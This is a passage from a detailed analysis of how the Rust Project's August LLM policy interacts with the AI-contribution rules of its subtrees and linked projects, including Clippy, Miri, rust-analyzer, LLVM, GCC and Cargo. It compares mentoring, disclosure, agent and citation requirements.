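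If the compiler change is harmless enough for the agent to make, the agent must still stop at Clippy's files and direct the contributor to Clippy's repository. The contributor can't do much there yet, because that repository builds against one fixed nightly version of the compiler, and code that uses a new function name won't compile until a nightly includes that name. If the contributor merges the compiler change first and repairs Clippy afterwards, they risk the broken nightlies that led the project to give up submodules for these tools. In practice, the contributor has to write the repair by hand and include it in the compiler PR, though they may have the agent explain what went wrong first.

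It isn't clear that the gate was written with this case in mind. Its only worked example is a bug in Cargo itself. It also sends the agent to *Contributing to Rust* and the developer guide to identify the owner, and both allow subtree edits that accompany a compiler change. An agent might take that as permission, but the ban on editing external source has no such exception. The instructions also tell agents to stop when a rule bans the work, so the literal reading is safer.

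The instructions in `AGENTS.md` govern the agent's conduct and can't create obligations for people. A contributor who asks a chatbot for the Clippy repair and pastes it into the file therefore hasn't broken a rule in `AGENTS.md`. They still have to follow the LLM rules written for people, and a reviewer in the main repository can always decline to review LLM-created code.

The ban also fits poorly with the Rust Project's August policy, under which documentation for LLMs may only summarise what is already there for people. `AGENTS.md` is somewhat looser and allows stricter limits on agents where people can use their discretion. That allowance covers ordinary tool bugs, because the Rust Project's *Contributing to Rust* only asks people to "prefer" the upstream repository, but it is a poor justification for banning a repair that the guide asks people to make.

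### Does the August policy cover a direct edit?

A PR might contain a compiler change written by hand and a repair to Miri made with an LLM. If the August policy covers Miri's files in the main repository, the author must find a willing reviewer in advance and meet the other conditions for LLM-created code. If it doesn't, the policy doesn't apply to the only LLM-created part of the PR.

The scope section supports the second answer, since it excludes subtrees without distinguishing between a sync and a direct edit. But its drafters may not have meant to exclude direct edits. According to Nelson's announcement, the people affected include anyone who authors a PR with LLM-generated code "on rust-lang/rust", with no exception for subtree files. And jyn514's moderation argument for leaving subtrees out fits the tools' own PR queues, whereas a direct edit takes up the time of a reviewer in the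 main repository.

The exclusion also leaves a gap if no other rule applies. Clippy's policy covers people participating in `rust-lang/rust-clippy`, and Miri's covers people opening a PR or issue with Miri. Someone who edits either tool in a compiler PR does neither, at least until the sync back upstream. The gap hardly matters for Clippy, because its rule is nearly the same as the August policy. It matters for Miri because, upstream, an author needs a Miri maintainer as a mentor before submitting LLM-generated code. In the main repository, a compiler reviewer could approve that code, and Miri's maintainers might first see it in a sync.

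The text as written probably excludes direct edits, but a contributor has little reason to rely on that. Anyone who fills in the PR template will disclose the LLM's part in the repair anyway. Asking the reviewer beforehand takes little more effort, and for Miri, asking one of its maintainers as well would be sensible.

### Is a sync PR LLM-created?

The policy defines text "originally created by an LLM" but not an LLM-created PR. A sync of 16 commits might include one with LLM-generated code that Miri's maintainers accepted under their own rule. If editing can't change the origin of LLM-generated text, copying a commit with Josh presumably can't either. On that view, the sync PR contains LLM-created code, and the PR's author should disclose this.

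The conditions for LLM-created code would be hard to meet for a whole sync PR. Its author and reviewer would both have to commit to understanding the code fully, but the author may have written none of it and the PR may have no assigned reviewer. Someone would have to repeat the work that Miri's reviewers had already done. The policy excludes subtrees, apparently to avoid requiring that. The Rust Project's *Reviewing with LLMs* explains how reviewers in the main repository should label and check LLM-created PRs, but it has no instructions for syncs.

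Syncs from the main repository into Miri raise the same difficulty. Miri's rule requires the author of a PR with LLM-generated code to name a mentor and write the description personally. A bot that opens a sync containing an LLM-written fix can do neither. Under a strict reading, the sync would break the rule because of something a compiler contributor did weeks earlier, which Miri's maintainers seem unlikely to have intended.

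The more workable reading is that an LLM rule applies when a person first submits the code, and a sync only copies the result. But syncs sometimes contain new work. Jung had to repair a build during the February sync, and Krones added a commit called "Fix sync fallout" to Clippy in autumn 2026. There is no sign that either used an LLM. If a maintainer did use one for such a repair, the repair would be new code, and the earlier review of the synced code, upstream or in the main repository, would be no reason to exempt it.

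## The rules that subtree teams have set

Of the ten subtree projects, Clippy, Miri and rust-analyzer have published LLM rules. Clippy follows the August policy. Miri bans LLM-generated code unless a maintainer has agreed to mentor the contributor, and rust-analyzer allows it if the contributor understands the code. All three are tools that programmers run on their own code. The subtrees that go into the compiler or the standard library have no known LLM rule, though the evidence is weaker for some than for others.

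### Clippy follows the August policy

As of 4 September 2026, Clippy's page on LLM use is mostly a link to the August policy, which the team tells contributors to read and follow in Clippy's repository. The team has also accepted all later changes to the policy in advance, because it wants the two repositories to stay aligned.

Clippy contributors have to read "rust-lang/rust" in the policy as "rust-lang/rust-clippy", the ratifying teams as the Clippy team, and "diagnostics" as roughly everything that Clippy shows its users. They can ignore passages that concern only the compiler or the language.

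The ban on LLM-created diagnostics has a wider effect on Clippy than on the compiler, because Clippy exists to issue warnings, while error messages are a small part of a compiler. A typical lint consists of a message, a documentation entry and code that recognises a pattern. An LLM may help only with the code, so contributors must write the message and documentation by hand.

If Clippy counts only its own merges toward the circuit breaker, as the substitutions suggest, a fairly small number of LLM-created PRs could trip it. Clippy's log shows 38 merged PRs in about three weeks of October 2026. At that pace, around 40 LLM-created PRs in six weeks would be enough to pause further ones.

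### If the August policy changes or ends

The Clippy team has no vote on the policy it follows, because the Rust Project's amendment rules give a vote only to the five ratifying teams. Any change those teams make, including a new ban, would apply to Clippy's contributors the same day. For example, if the teams stopped requiring disclosure for trivial auto-completions, an idea that one reply in the *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* thread was open to, Clippy's contributors could stop disclosing them immediately.

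The Clippy team has less say over the policy than the five ratifying teams do, but it can leave at any time because it controls the page that adopts the policy. The substitutions may also let it leave under the policy's own terms. If "ratifying teams" means "the Clippy team", then that team alone can amend or dissolve the policy as it applies to Clippy. None of the five ratifying teams can do this for itself, which was part of Mandry's complaint in June.

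That could change, because the Clippy team has promised to settle doubtful cases itself only "until the policy itself is updated to include Clippy". If the five teams extended the policy to Clippy, the Clippy team would presumably become a ratifying team. It could then block amendments, but it would no longer have a clear right to withdraw on its own.

Clippy's page has no fallback in case the ratifying teams dissolve the policy or the leadership council ends it. Because Clippy follows another repository's policy, it would then most likely have no LLM rule until its team wrote one, although the team could decide to keep the last version. A rule from a future project-wide LLM committee would cause less confusion, since it would override both the original policy and Clippy's version.

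### What "critical" means in a linter

The August policy's non-critical condition is about soundness, so it suits a compiler better than a linter, which examines programs without compiling them. Taken literally, it would make nearly all of Clippy non-critical.

A bug in Clippy can still damage someone's program, because many lints suggest replacement code and Clippy can apply some suggestions automatically. In October 2026, according to Clippy's log, the team merged a fix for the `double_comparisons` lint, whose suggestion dropped required parentheses. Missing parentheses can stop code from compiling or, worse, change what it computes. It would be reasonable to treat lints that rewrite code as critical, whatever their effect on soundness.

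The Clippy team hasn't yet decided which areas are critical. It plans to define them more precisely over time and expects to use whatever tooling the main repository adopts for marking them. The Rust Project's reviewing guide, which Clippy recommends, makes reviewers responsible for checking whether an LLM-created PR touches a disallowed area. Clippy's reviewers can't fully do this because nobody has listed Clippy's disallowed areas. As of late October, none of the 100 most recent commits mentioned the LLM page, so the list was probably still missing then.

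Contributors may have more trouble with the requirement to find a willing reviewer before opening an LLM-created PR. Ordinary PRs can wait in the queue until somebody has time. Writing for the Clippy team in July, blyxyas (2026) reported in *Together for a healthier Clippy* that the project had been short of reviewing capacity for months and that, unlike some other Rust teams, it had no funded members.

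blyxyas didn't blame LLMs for the shortage and thanked contributors for their high-quality PRs. This fits the Rust project's claim that subtrees lacked the main repository's moderation problems. But a project can be short of reviewers without a flood of bad PRs, and in that case good LLM-created PRs may not find a reviewer either.

### Miri requires a mentor

As of 31 August 2026, Miri's contribution guide allows private use of LLMs but prohibits contributors from posting LLM-generated code, documentation or text in a PR or issue, with three exceptions.

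Machine translation is allowed, but the guide recommends dedicated services such as DeepL over general-purpose LLMs, on the grounds that LLMs are more likely to alter the meaning. An issue may contain a clearly separated LLM-generated section, but the author must personally write and verify the rest, which must make sense on its own. A contributor may submit LLM-generated code if a Miri maintainer has agreed in advance to mentor them and reviews the code. The PR must state that it contains such code and name the mentor, and the contributor must write the description.

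The mentor rule, like the August policy's "pre-arranged" condition, requires a conversation before the PR. In the main repository, a reviewer agrees to review an LLM-created PR and may have no further contact with its author, while in Miri a maintainer agrees to mentor a person. The rule doesn't define mentoring, but the word suggests a longer commitment, and one agreement could presumably cover several PRs.

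The August policy also treats newcomers and established contributors differently, but Miri's guide doesn't. Read literally, the guide would require even a Miri maintainer to find another maintainer as a mentor. The rule was probably meant for outside contributors, but it doesn't exempt maintainers.

Miri's rule is also stricter about small changes because, unlike the August policy, it has no exception for trivial ones. Even an auto-completed line that a contributor could have typed identically by hand counts as LLM-generated code and needs a mentor, though it seems unlikely that anyone would enforce this.

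Once a contributor has a mentor, though, Miri's rule is the looser of the two. It has no non-critical condition, so a mentored newcomer could submit LLM-generated changes to any part of Miri. Parts of Miri are arguably critical. For example, the Rust Project can run the standard library's tests in Miri, so an error that made Miri miss a class of bugs could hide soundness problems in code that every Rust program uses. Miri's maintainers have left it to the mentor to notice such risks.

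They may have done so because the Miri team already discusses large changes with contributors. Anyone planning work too big for one PR should talk to the team before writing much code, agree on a goal and then a design, and only then finish the implementation. According to the guide, a draft written too early may need significant reworking. Under the mentor rule, even a small patch needs the same early contact if an LLM wrote it.

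### rust-analyzer requires understanding

rust-analyzer's maintainers start by allowing LLMs. As of 1 September 2026, rust-analyzer's policy permits AI tools for contributions and leaves the contributor responsible for the result. No prior agreement is necessary. A person must understand the work that the AI produced and be able to explain it in their own words, both in the PR description and in answers to questions.

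The maintainers are stricter about conversation. They expect people to write comments and issue descriptions themselves, and they may hide comments that they believe are AI-generated. They also ask contributors not to copy an AI's answers to maintainers' questions. A contributor may quote a short piece of AI output if they mark it and explain why it is relevant. Non-native English speakers may have an AI edit their comments, as long as the result reflects their voice. If they use AI to translate, the maintainers recommend writing in their native language and adding the translation in a quotation block.

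Autonomous agents may not open PRs or issues, and the maintainers will close any PR that they believe an agent created on its own. Agents may still write the code, and the Rust Project's undated instructions for agents working on rust-analyzer tell them to find similar existing code first, reproduce a bug with a focused test before fixing it, and avoid adding small helper crates without strong justification. The main repository's instructions, by contrast, tell an agent given a rust-analyzer bug to stop and redirect the user.

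Those instructions also include a slightly inaccurate summary of the AI policy. They tell agents that the human contributor must disclose AI use "as required by the policy", but the policy only "kindly" asks for disclosure.

### Easy issues and analysis code

rust-analyzer has two further restrictions, and each protects something that a correct patch might not provide.

The first rule covers issues labeled both `E-easy` and `E-has-instructions`. Contributors may use AI to understand the code for these issues but not to write any of it. The maintainers explain that they could usually fix such an issue faster than they could write instructions for it. They write the instructions so that a newcomer can learn the codebase, and a newcomer who hands the task to an LLM "annihilates this benefit".

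The Rust Project's guide for LLM-created compiler code gives similar advice, which Clippy's page passes on as a suggestion. The guide advises against using an LLM for any `E-easy` issue, with or without instructions, and tells contributors to ask before working on issues that offer a mentor.

The second restriction concerns analysis, the part of rust-analyzer that works out what Rust code means. It includes type inference, name resolution and macro expansion, and most of it is in five crates: parser, mbe, hir-expand, hir-def and hir-ty. Anyone who uses AI for a change there must cite the rustc code responsible for the same behaviour. If it isn't obvious how the change follows from that code, they must explain the connection.

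The reason is that rust-analyzer reimplements much of what rustc does, and programmers expect the two to agree. If rustc accepts an expression and rust-analyzer infers a different type for it, the editor may display an error in a correct program. The maintainers think it's almost impossible to get the analysis fully right with a different method from rustc's, and they don't want contributors to guess at fixes without looking at the rustc code.

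An LLM makes guessing easy. Suppose rust-analyzer reports a false type error, and an LLM finds that adding a condition makes the error disappear. The new test passes and the patch looks sensible. But rustc may accept the expression because of a general rule, in which case rust-analyzer will still be wrong about other programs that rely on that rule. A contributor who has to find the relevant function in rustc has a good chance of noticing this. The reviewer can also compare the patch with the cited function.

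The citation rule covers more private use than the August policy or Miri's guide. It applies even if the contributor used AI only to analyse the bug and wrote every line by hand. In the main repository and in Miri, that counts as private use and needs no citation. Reviewers can't see this kind of use, so the rule depends almost entirely on the contributor's honesty.

It's also odd that the rule covers only AI users. Someone who guesses at a fix without an LLM can depart from rustc just as badly, so the stated reason would support asking everyone for a citation. The maintainers presumably think that people who use AI are more likely to skip reading the compiler's code, but they give no evidence.

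### How the text grew from uv's policy

rust-analyzer's policy began as an adaptation of a rule from outside the Rust Project. uv is a package manager for Python, written in Rust by the company Astral. In a copy dated 14 June 2026, rust-analyzer's *AI POLICY* ends with an acknowledgement that it was "adapted from" uv's AI policy. The rust-analyzer text links to one exact version of the original, in a repository that belongs to Astral. The rust-analyzer version still has phrases such as "the foundational nature of our projects", where the plural is probably left over from a company with several.

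The main ideas in rust-analyzer's policy closely match those in an undated copy of uv's contribution guidance. Under uv's guidance, contributors should write comments in their own words, a human must fully understand the LLM's work, and agents may not contribute autonomously. Contributors should also generally plan the change themselves and use an LLM to assist with the work rather than drive it. rust-analyzer's policy has no such requirement, so a contributor may submit an LLM's design if they understand it.

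uv's guidance and rust-analyzer's policy also give different reasons for human involvement. uv's reason is that LLMs can't yet reason correctly about complex codebases, while rust-analyzer's is how much other people depend on the software. As models improve, uv's reason will weaken more than rust-analyzer's.

The first version already had the rules on comments, explanations, agents and translation. The maintainers then made three additions:

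| Version | Date of copy | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14 June 2026 | The text adapted from uv |
| Second | Unknown | No AI-written code for easy issues with instructions |
| Third | 26 July 2026 | A request to disclose AI use |
| Fourth | 1 September 2026 | Citations of rustc code for changes to analysis |

The second version of rust-analyzer's *AI POLICY* has no disclosure request, so it predates the third. The July copy has the request but not the citation rule. By September the maintainers had also changed "adapted from" to "inspired by". The new wording is fair because the additions on easy issues and on rustc come from rust-analyzer's own circumstances.

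### Which rules came before the August policy

Of the three rules, only Clippy's is plainly a response to the August policy. The Rust Project had not yet merged that policy on 12 June, so the Clippy team adopted it between then and 4 September.

rust-analyzer's policy almost certainly came first. Its initial version existed by 14 June, when the August policy was still a proposal or had only just been merged, and the maintainers credited uv rather than the proposal. They had also added the disclosure request by 26 July, ten days before Nelson announced the August policy. They may still have known about the proposal, which had been public since April. The citation rule arrived between 26 July and 1 September, so it could fall on either side of the announcement.

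Miri's rule is harder to date. It existed by 31 August, and its text doesn't refer to the August policy. Both documents allow marked LLM content only if the author's own part can "stand on its own". That phrase may have been copied from one document to the other, or it may have come from the same discussions within the project, so it doesn't show which rule was written first.

At least one subtree team, rust-analyzer's, decided on its own to regulate LLMs before the main repository's policy took effect, although according to the proposal, subtrees were under no time pressure to do so. The team's policy doesn't include figures on how many LLM-written PRs the maintainers were receiving.

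### The three rules compared

The table gives each rule as of the date in its first row. In Clippy's column, most entries come from the August policy.

| | Clippy | Miri | rust-analyzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of text | 4 September 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| First adopted | Between 12 June and 4 September 2026 | By 31 August 2026 | By 14 June 2026 |
| Code | Allowed under the August policy's conditions | Banned without a mentor | Allowed if the contributor understands it, except for easy issues with instructions |
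| Prose | Banned in comments, documentation and user-facing output, with exceptions for trivial changes, translation and marked quotations | Banned, except for translation and a separate section in an issue | Banned in comments to maintainers, except for language editing, translation and short marked quotations |
| Prior agreement | A reviewer agrees to review the PR | A maintainer agrees to mentor the contributor | None |
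| Disclosure of LLM-written code | Required | Required, with the mentor's name | Requested |
| Agents | No separate rule, but a person must write the PR description | No separate rule, but a person must write the PR description | May not open PRs or issues on their own |
| Sensitive areas | Code that affects soundness, with "critical" still to be defined | None listed | Analysis code, which needs a citation of rustc |

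### One bug fix in three repositories

Suppose a programmer who has never contributed to Clippy, Miri or rust-analyzer finds that all three mishandle the same unusual but valid expression. Clippy prints a needless warning, Miri reports undefined behaviour that isn't there, and rust-analyzer shows a false type error. The programmer has a coding agent prepare a fix for each tool, with twenty lines of code, a test, a documentation comment and a PR description.

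**In Clippy**, the programmer has to find a reviewer before opening the PR. The reviewer must be willing to take an LLM-created PR and will be assigned to it. The Rust Project's guide suggests asking in the #llm-mentoring Zulip channel, with a message about one's experience and the problem to be solved. Removing a false warning is very unlikely to affect soundness, so the reviewer would probably accept the change as non-critical.

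The programmer then replaces the agent's documentation comment and PR description with their own, and writes a disclosure. The guide also recommends writing the commit messages by hand and checking that the test fails without the fix and passes with it. If the fix changes the wording of a warning, the programmer has to write that too.

**In Miri**, the programmer can submit the agent's code and test only if a maintainer agrees to mentor them. They must write the description themselves and name the mentor in it. They should probably remove the documentation comment, because the mentor exception mentions only code. Without a mentor, they can study the agent's code and write their own fix, or open an issue that describes the false report in their own words and puts the agent's analysis in a separate section.

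**In rust-analyzer**, the programmer must open the PR themselves, but can do so straight away unless the issue carries both restricted labels. They write the description and should disclose the agent's part. The documentation comment can probably stay, since the ban on AI-written prose concerns communication with maintainers. But a false type error most likely comes from type inference, so the programmer has to find the code in rustc that handles the expression and explain how the fix follows from it. This could easily take someone new to both codebases longer than finding a reviewer for Clippy.

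The order changes if the programmer used the agent only to find the cause and wrote the fixes by hand. Clippy and Miri would treat the PRs like any others, but rust-analyzer would still require the citation. Being a member of the rust-lang organisation would matter only in Clippy, where the non-critical condition doesn't apply to members.

### Subtrees in the compiler and standard library

Among the other seven subtrees, compiler-builtins has the strongest case for a rule because its code becomes part of `core`, the lowest layer of the standard library. Neither the December 2025 nor the February 2026 version of its *How to contribute* has a rule on LLMs. Both are older than the August policy, so the maintainers may have added one since.

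Much of the work the guide describes is the kind people often give to an LLM. A contributor picks a missing routine, translates it from LLVM's C version into Rust, adds a test that compares the two and opens a PR. The guide warns about mistakes that are easy to make in translation. For example, some operators have different precedence in C and Rust, so an expression copied symbol for symbol can produce a different result. C also converts between number types implicitly, while Rust needs explicit conversions.

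Tests catch many such errors, whoever made them. The project can test every possible input, about 4.3 billion in all, for mathematical functions that take one 32-bit number or two 16-bit numbers. For larger inputs it has to sample. The automatic checks run these long tests whenever someone changes relevant files.

This makes the missing rule less worrying for arithmetic code. But the crate also has low-level memory routines, and passing a set of tests doesn't prove that unsafe code is sound. The August policy discourages LLM use in soundness-sensitive code for this reason. Under the compiler-builtins guide as it stood in February, a contributor could submit an LLM-written memory routine without telling the reviewer and still not break any of the project's published LLM rules.

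Searches found no LLM rule for stdarch, rustfmt or the two alternative code generators, but there could still be one in a contribution guide or PR template. It remains unclear whether portable-simd or the developer guide has an LLM rule.

| Subtree | Ends up in | LLM rule |
|---|---|---|
| compiler-builtins | Standard library | None in the contribution guide as of February 2026 |
| stdarch | Standard library | None found |
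| portable-simd | Standard library | Not established |
| rustc_codegen_cranelift | Compiler | None found |
| rustc_codegen_gcc | Compiler | None found |
| rustfmt | Shipped tools | None found |
| rustc-dev-guide | Documentation | Not established |

The August policy doesn't fill these gaps, but reviewers can still reject a patch or ask how the author wrote it. Anyone planning to send LLM-written code to one of these projects should ask its maintainers first, especially if the project is one of the three that go into the standard library.

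Work on the GCC code generator can also involve changes to GCC, which has its own rule on LLMs. GCC's *AI Policy* excludes, for now, any legally significant contribution that includes or derives from LLM-generated content. The policy covers GCC's source code, not the Rust code that connects rustc to GCC. A contributor could therefore fix the Rust side of a bug with an LLM's help, but GCC would not accept an LLM-written patch for its side.

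The developer guide contains the Rust Project's advice on writing and reviewing LLM-created code, but as a subtree it is outside the August policy, including the ban on LLM-created documentation. The Rust Project also exempts changes to that advice from the five-team approval procedure. The August policy therefore does not prevent a contributor from having an LLM draft a new paragraph on using LLMs responsibly, or the guide's ordinary reviewers from accepting it.

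## Submodules: Cargo, LLVM and other linked projects

Contributors have to change a submodule's code in the linked repository, under that repository's rules, so it is usually clear which LLM rule applies. It can be less clear when they edit a subtree's files. LLVM, which generates most Rust machine code, allows LLM-written patches that a person has checked. GCC declines nearly all LLM-written patches, and Cargo has no known rule.

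### What a reviewer sees

In the main repository, a submodule update replaces one commit identifier with another. The PR shows the two identifiers but none of the changed code, so a reviewer has to compare the two commits in the linked repository. The update normally brings in everything merged between them, so a maintainer who wants one urgent fix usually gets other recent changes too.

Some of these one-line changes are accidents, though they look much like deliberate changes in the PR. Beránek and Jung say it is relatively common for someone to commit an unrelated submodule change, because git sometimes leaves a submodule on the wrong commit when a developer switches branches.

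An LLM could write the new identifier under the August policy's exception for trivial changes, since there is only one way to write it, but the author would still have to disclose the LLM's use. A coding agent also needs an explicit request and a named reviewer. It isn't clear whether an agent may update LLVM's identifier. The Rust Project's agent instructions allow updates to an "integration pointer" but ban soundness-sensitive changes, including changes to code generation, and a new version of LLVM can change the machine code of every Rust program.

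The Rust Project's *Cargo Team*, the team's charter as of July 2026, says the team can approve merges in the main repository, primarily for submodule updates. A new version of Cargo can therefore enter a nightly without approval from any of the five ratifying teams. A PR that updates the Cargo submodule may even be outside the August policy, which applies only to the work of teams that have ratified it. This makes little practical difference, because the PR contains little that the policy could regulate except its description.

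### A change that touches both sides

Suppose a developer changes the format of the messages that rustc sends to Cargo, and Cargo can no longer read them. Under the procedure that Beránek and Jung describe, the developer has to get three PRs merged:

1. The first changes the compiler in the main repository, where the August policy applies.
2. The second repairs Cargo in Cargo's repository, under the Cargo team's rules.
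3. The third, again in the main repository, points the submodule at the repaired version.

If an LLM wrote the repair, the August policy would be hard to apply to it. By the third PR, Cargo's team has already reviewed and merged the code, so the main repository's reviewer can't agree in advance to review it. They also can't have the author add a test in that PR. They can accept the new commit, reject it or ask for a different one. Rejecting it would leave Cargo broken and hold up any other changes in the same update.

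Under the policy, the author and reviewer should also fully understand LLM-created code. That might be possible for a small Cargo update, but a new major version of LLVM contains thousands of commits. The circuit breaker counts PRs, so an update that brought in a hundred LLM-written changes would count as one LLM-created PR at most.

### LLVM requires a human in the loop

As of September 2026, LLVM's AI tool policy lets contributors use any tools they like but requires a "human in the loop". Contributors must read and review all LLM-generated code and text before asking anyone else to look at it. They count as the author, are fully accountable for the result, and should be able to answer a reviewer's questions. New contributors should start with small changes that they fully understand. The policy discourages them from simply passing a reviewer's comments to an LLM, since nobody learns anything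 that way.

The policy's adoption date is unclear. LLVM's source repository had nearly the same text in July 2026. Some of the wording comes from a Fedora Linux project proposal that the drafters consulted on 1 October 2025, so this version is probably no older than that.

LLVM expects contributors to label contributions that contain a substantial amount of tool-generated content, which they can do in the PR description or with an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message. The policy doesn't define "substantial", but the threshold is higher than in the main Rust repository, where even a trivial completion needs disclosure. The labels are meant to help reviewers, and LLVM doesn't aim to track which parts of its code an LLM generated.

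LLVM's policy bars agents from acting in the project's online spaces without human approval, and gives GitHub's @claude agent as an example. It also bans automated review tools from publishing comments that no person has checked, but contributors may opt in to a tool that keeps a person involved. This is stricter than Rust's policy, which doesn't require anyone to approve a review bot's individual reviews once a maintainer has approved the bot for the main Rust repository. LLVM has made one exception, for a bot that uses LLMs to help maintain the Bazel build system's files.

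LLVM bans using AI tools to "fix" issues labeled "good first issue", even for experienced contributors. These issues are rarely urgent and exist to teach newcomers the codebase. rust-analyzer has a similar ban but lets people use AI to understand the code. LLVM's ban doesn't mention using AI only to learn.

LLVM's rules on prose are much more permissive than the main Rust repository's. An LLVM contributor may generate documentation with an LLM, check and edit it, and submit it as a PR. Rust's August policy bans this, even if the contributor edits the text heavily. LLVM strongly recommends that contributors write their own PR descriptions but doesn't require it.

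The policy is mainly about reviewers' time. It uses the term "extractive contribution", from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*, for a change that takes more effort to review and merge than it is worth to the project. LLVM's maintainers often used to review any patch they received, because sending one suggested that the author might become a long-term contributor. LLMs make patches easier to produce and leave more of the work to reviewers.

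A maintainer who thinks a PR breaks LLVM's policy can post a standard reply asking the author to justify the PR's value. Maintainers can also mark it `extractive` to help other reviewers decide what to look at first. If the author doesn't improve the PR, moderators may lock the discussion. LLVM acknowledges that nobody can weigh these factors objectively and leaves the decision to maintainers. Its policy has no specific penalty for concealing LLM use, whereas deliberate misrepresentation in the main Rust repository violates the Code of Conduct.

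LLVM's policy also covers copyright, which jyn514 kept out of the discussion of Rust's policy. Contributors must have the right to submit their code, and regenerating copyrighted material with an AI tool doesn't remove the copyright. LLVM will remove contributions that violate this rule.

### Rust's own copy of LLVM

The LLVM submodule links to a modified copy in the rust-lang organisation, not to LLVM's own repository. According to the Rust Project's *Updating LLVM*, this copy accepts only workarounds for build problems in Rust's CI and changes that LLVM has already merged. The only exception is an older patch for SGX, Intel's technology for protected areas of memory. The copy's README, *Rust's fork of LLVM*, describes the copy as little more than a place to adjust LLVM's source for Rust's build.

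Nearly all new code in Rust's copy therefore has to satisfy LLVM's AI policy first. If LLVM rejects an LLM-written optimisation, its author can't get it into Rust by sending it to the copy instead. The build workarounds are an exception, because people may write them specifically for Rust. Neither LLVM's policy nor the August policy covers a workaround sent only to the copy, and the Rust Project's update guide has no LLM rule for one. Workarounds are less worrying than changes to how LLVM compiles a program, though, since they are only supposed to solve build problems.

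A bug fix usually takes several PRs to get from LLVM to Rust. While LLVM still supports the version that Rust uses, LLVM's maintainers add the fix to their release branch for that version. One PR then merges that branch into Rust's copy of LLVM, and another updates the submodule. LLVM supports each release for two to three months. After that, contributors can copy individual fixes directly into Rust's copy if LLVM has already merged them.

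Anyone can propose such an update, but only people with write access to Rust's copy of LLVM can create the branches that Rust uses. Rust bases its copy on a version that LLVM has released or is about to release, never on LLVM's main development branch. The Rust Project's submodule list of 30 August 2026 includes an LLVM 23.1 branch dated 22 July 2026.

To move to a new major version of LLVM, contributors often have to update `llvm-wrapper` as well as the identifier. The wrapper is the C++ code in the main repository that connects rustc to LLVM. The compiler team owns it, so the August policy applies to it. A single PR may therefore include a few dozen lines of wrapper code that have to meet the policy, along with thousands of LLVM commits that are exempt. The guide suggests that merging the wrapper changes first in a separate PR is sometimes easiest. This would also make it clearer what the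 policy covers.

The project relies heavily on testing to check the new version. The guide recommends building and testing it on Linux, macOS and Windows if possible, then running several of the configurations that Rust's CI uses. These tests can catch faulty code, but a reviewer can't use them to determine whether a person or an LLM wrote it.

Some people also build Rust with a different LLVM. Rust supports the latest major version and usually one or two earlier ones, but the older versions often lack fixes for miscompilations, where a compiler produces incorrect machine code. The Rust Project warns that using them increases the risk of soundness bugs.

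### Cargo

Cargo's team has no known rule on LLM contributions. There is none in its July 2026 charter, in the Rust Project's *Contributing to Cargo* from the same month, or in the December 2025 version of *Process*, a chapter of the Rust Project's contributor guide. All three documents predate the August policy, so the team may have adopted a rule since.

The Cargo team's contributing file encourages people to discuss a design before writing code, and warns that the team will review only issues marked as accepted. A PR for an unapproved feature can therefore wait indefinitely, whether or not an LLM wrote it. This resembles the August policy's "pre-arranged" condition, but the team approves the task rather than agreeing to review LLM-created code. Someone could have an LLM write the whole patch for an accepted issue, without telling the reviewer, and not break any known Cargo LLM rule.

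A single team member other than the author can usually approve a small change. The Rust Project's charter counts bug fixes, documentation and new warnings as small changes. An LLM may therefore write a Cargo warning if the reviewer accepts it, but a person has to write a similar warning for rustc. Programmers see both warnings in the same terminal, and Cargo and rustc share a library for formatting their messages.

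Cargo's team could probably adopt an LLM rule much faster than the main repository did. Major changes to its process need consensus, which the team can reach at one of its weekly meetings. If it uses the formal procedure instead, it can skip the ten-day comment period once every member agrees.

### GCC

GCC adopted its policy days before Nelson announced Rust's. On 24 April 2026, GCC's steering committee approved a working group led by Jonathan Wakely, according to GCC's page on the group. The committee announced the policy on 29 July, according to *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (lechynte.srht.site, 2026). *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* (Rudra, 2026) divides open-source projects into those that require a responsible human and those that ban AI-generated contributions, and places GCC closer to the second group. LLVM clearly belongs to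 the first group.

GCC bans "legally significant" LLM-generated contributions, which lechynte.srht.site explains as those of roughly 15 lines or more, the length at which copyright matters. Maintainers may accept shorter LLM-generated changes and test cases of any length. GCC's *AI Policy* requires an "Assisted-by" tag on any LLM-generated content. A person must understand and submit the change, and only a person may certify the right to contribute it.

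Contributors may still use LLMs for research, debugging and finding bugs if they keep the output out of their contributions. They may also use LLMs to support a human review. GCC will reconsider the policy by the start of 2027.

GCC also exempts code it imports from other projects, and gives libsanitizer as an example. GCC takes this set of libraries, which detect errors in running programs, from LLVM. LLM-written code that GCC would refuse from its own contributors could therefore enter GCC through LLVM. The August policy allows much the same thing by excluding submodules, subtrees and dependencies.

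Rust's GCC submodule, like its LLVM one, links to a copy in the rust-lang organisation. GCC's policy covers what GCC accepts, but not what others add to their own copies. It is unclear whether Rust's copy takes patches that GCC hasn't merged, or whether it has an LLM rule.

### backtrace, the books and the remaining submodules

It is unclear whether the maintainers of the other submodules have published LLM rules. The most important of these submodules is backtrace, which is part of the standard library, but the August policy doesn't cover it or any other submodule.

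The books are less sensitive, but the boundary produces an odd result for them too. A contributor can't have an LLM write the documentation for a standard library function in the main repository, but the August policy wouldn't stop them from having one write a chapter of *The Rust Programming Language*, the introductory book in the `book` submodule. The book's maintainers decide whether to allow that.

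Under the Rust Project's developer guide, documentation submodules, including the books, may also temporarily fail to build or pass their tests, though this is very rare in practice. Their maintainers get a notification and should fix the problem quickly. The exception doesn't apply to beta and stable releases, or during the week before a new beta. Notifications are for build and test failures, so a wrong explanation that builds correctly wouldn't trigger one.

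| Submodule | LLM rule for the linked code | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| llvm-project | LLVM's policy for code from LLVM; none found for Rust's build workarounds | September 2026 for LLVM's policy |
| gcc | GCC's policy for code from GCC; not established for changes made only in Rust's copy | July 2026 for GCC's policy |
| cargo | None found | July 2026 |
| backtrace | Not established | None |
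| book, reference, nomicon, rust-by-example, edition-guide, embedded-book | Not established | None |
| enzyme, rustc-perf | Not established | None |

### One optimisation sent to LLVM or to rustc

rustc optimises programs in two stages. It first improves MIR, its own intermediate form of the program, and then normally hands the result to LLVM for further optimisation. Some improvements could go in either place.

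Suppose a newcomer has an LLM write an optimisation that replaces a short sequence of arithmetic operations with a faster one. The replacement is correct for ordinary numbers, but nobody has checked whether it handles overflow correctly. A mistake there could make a correct program produce wrong results or, in the worst case, access memory it shouldn't.

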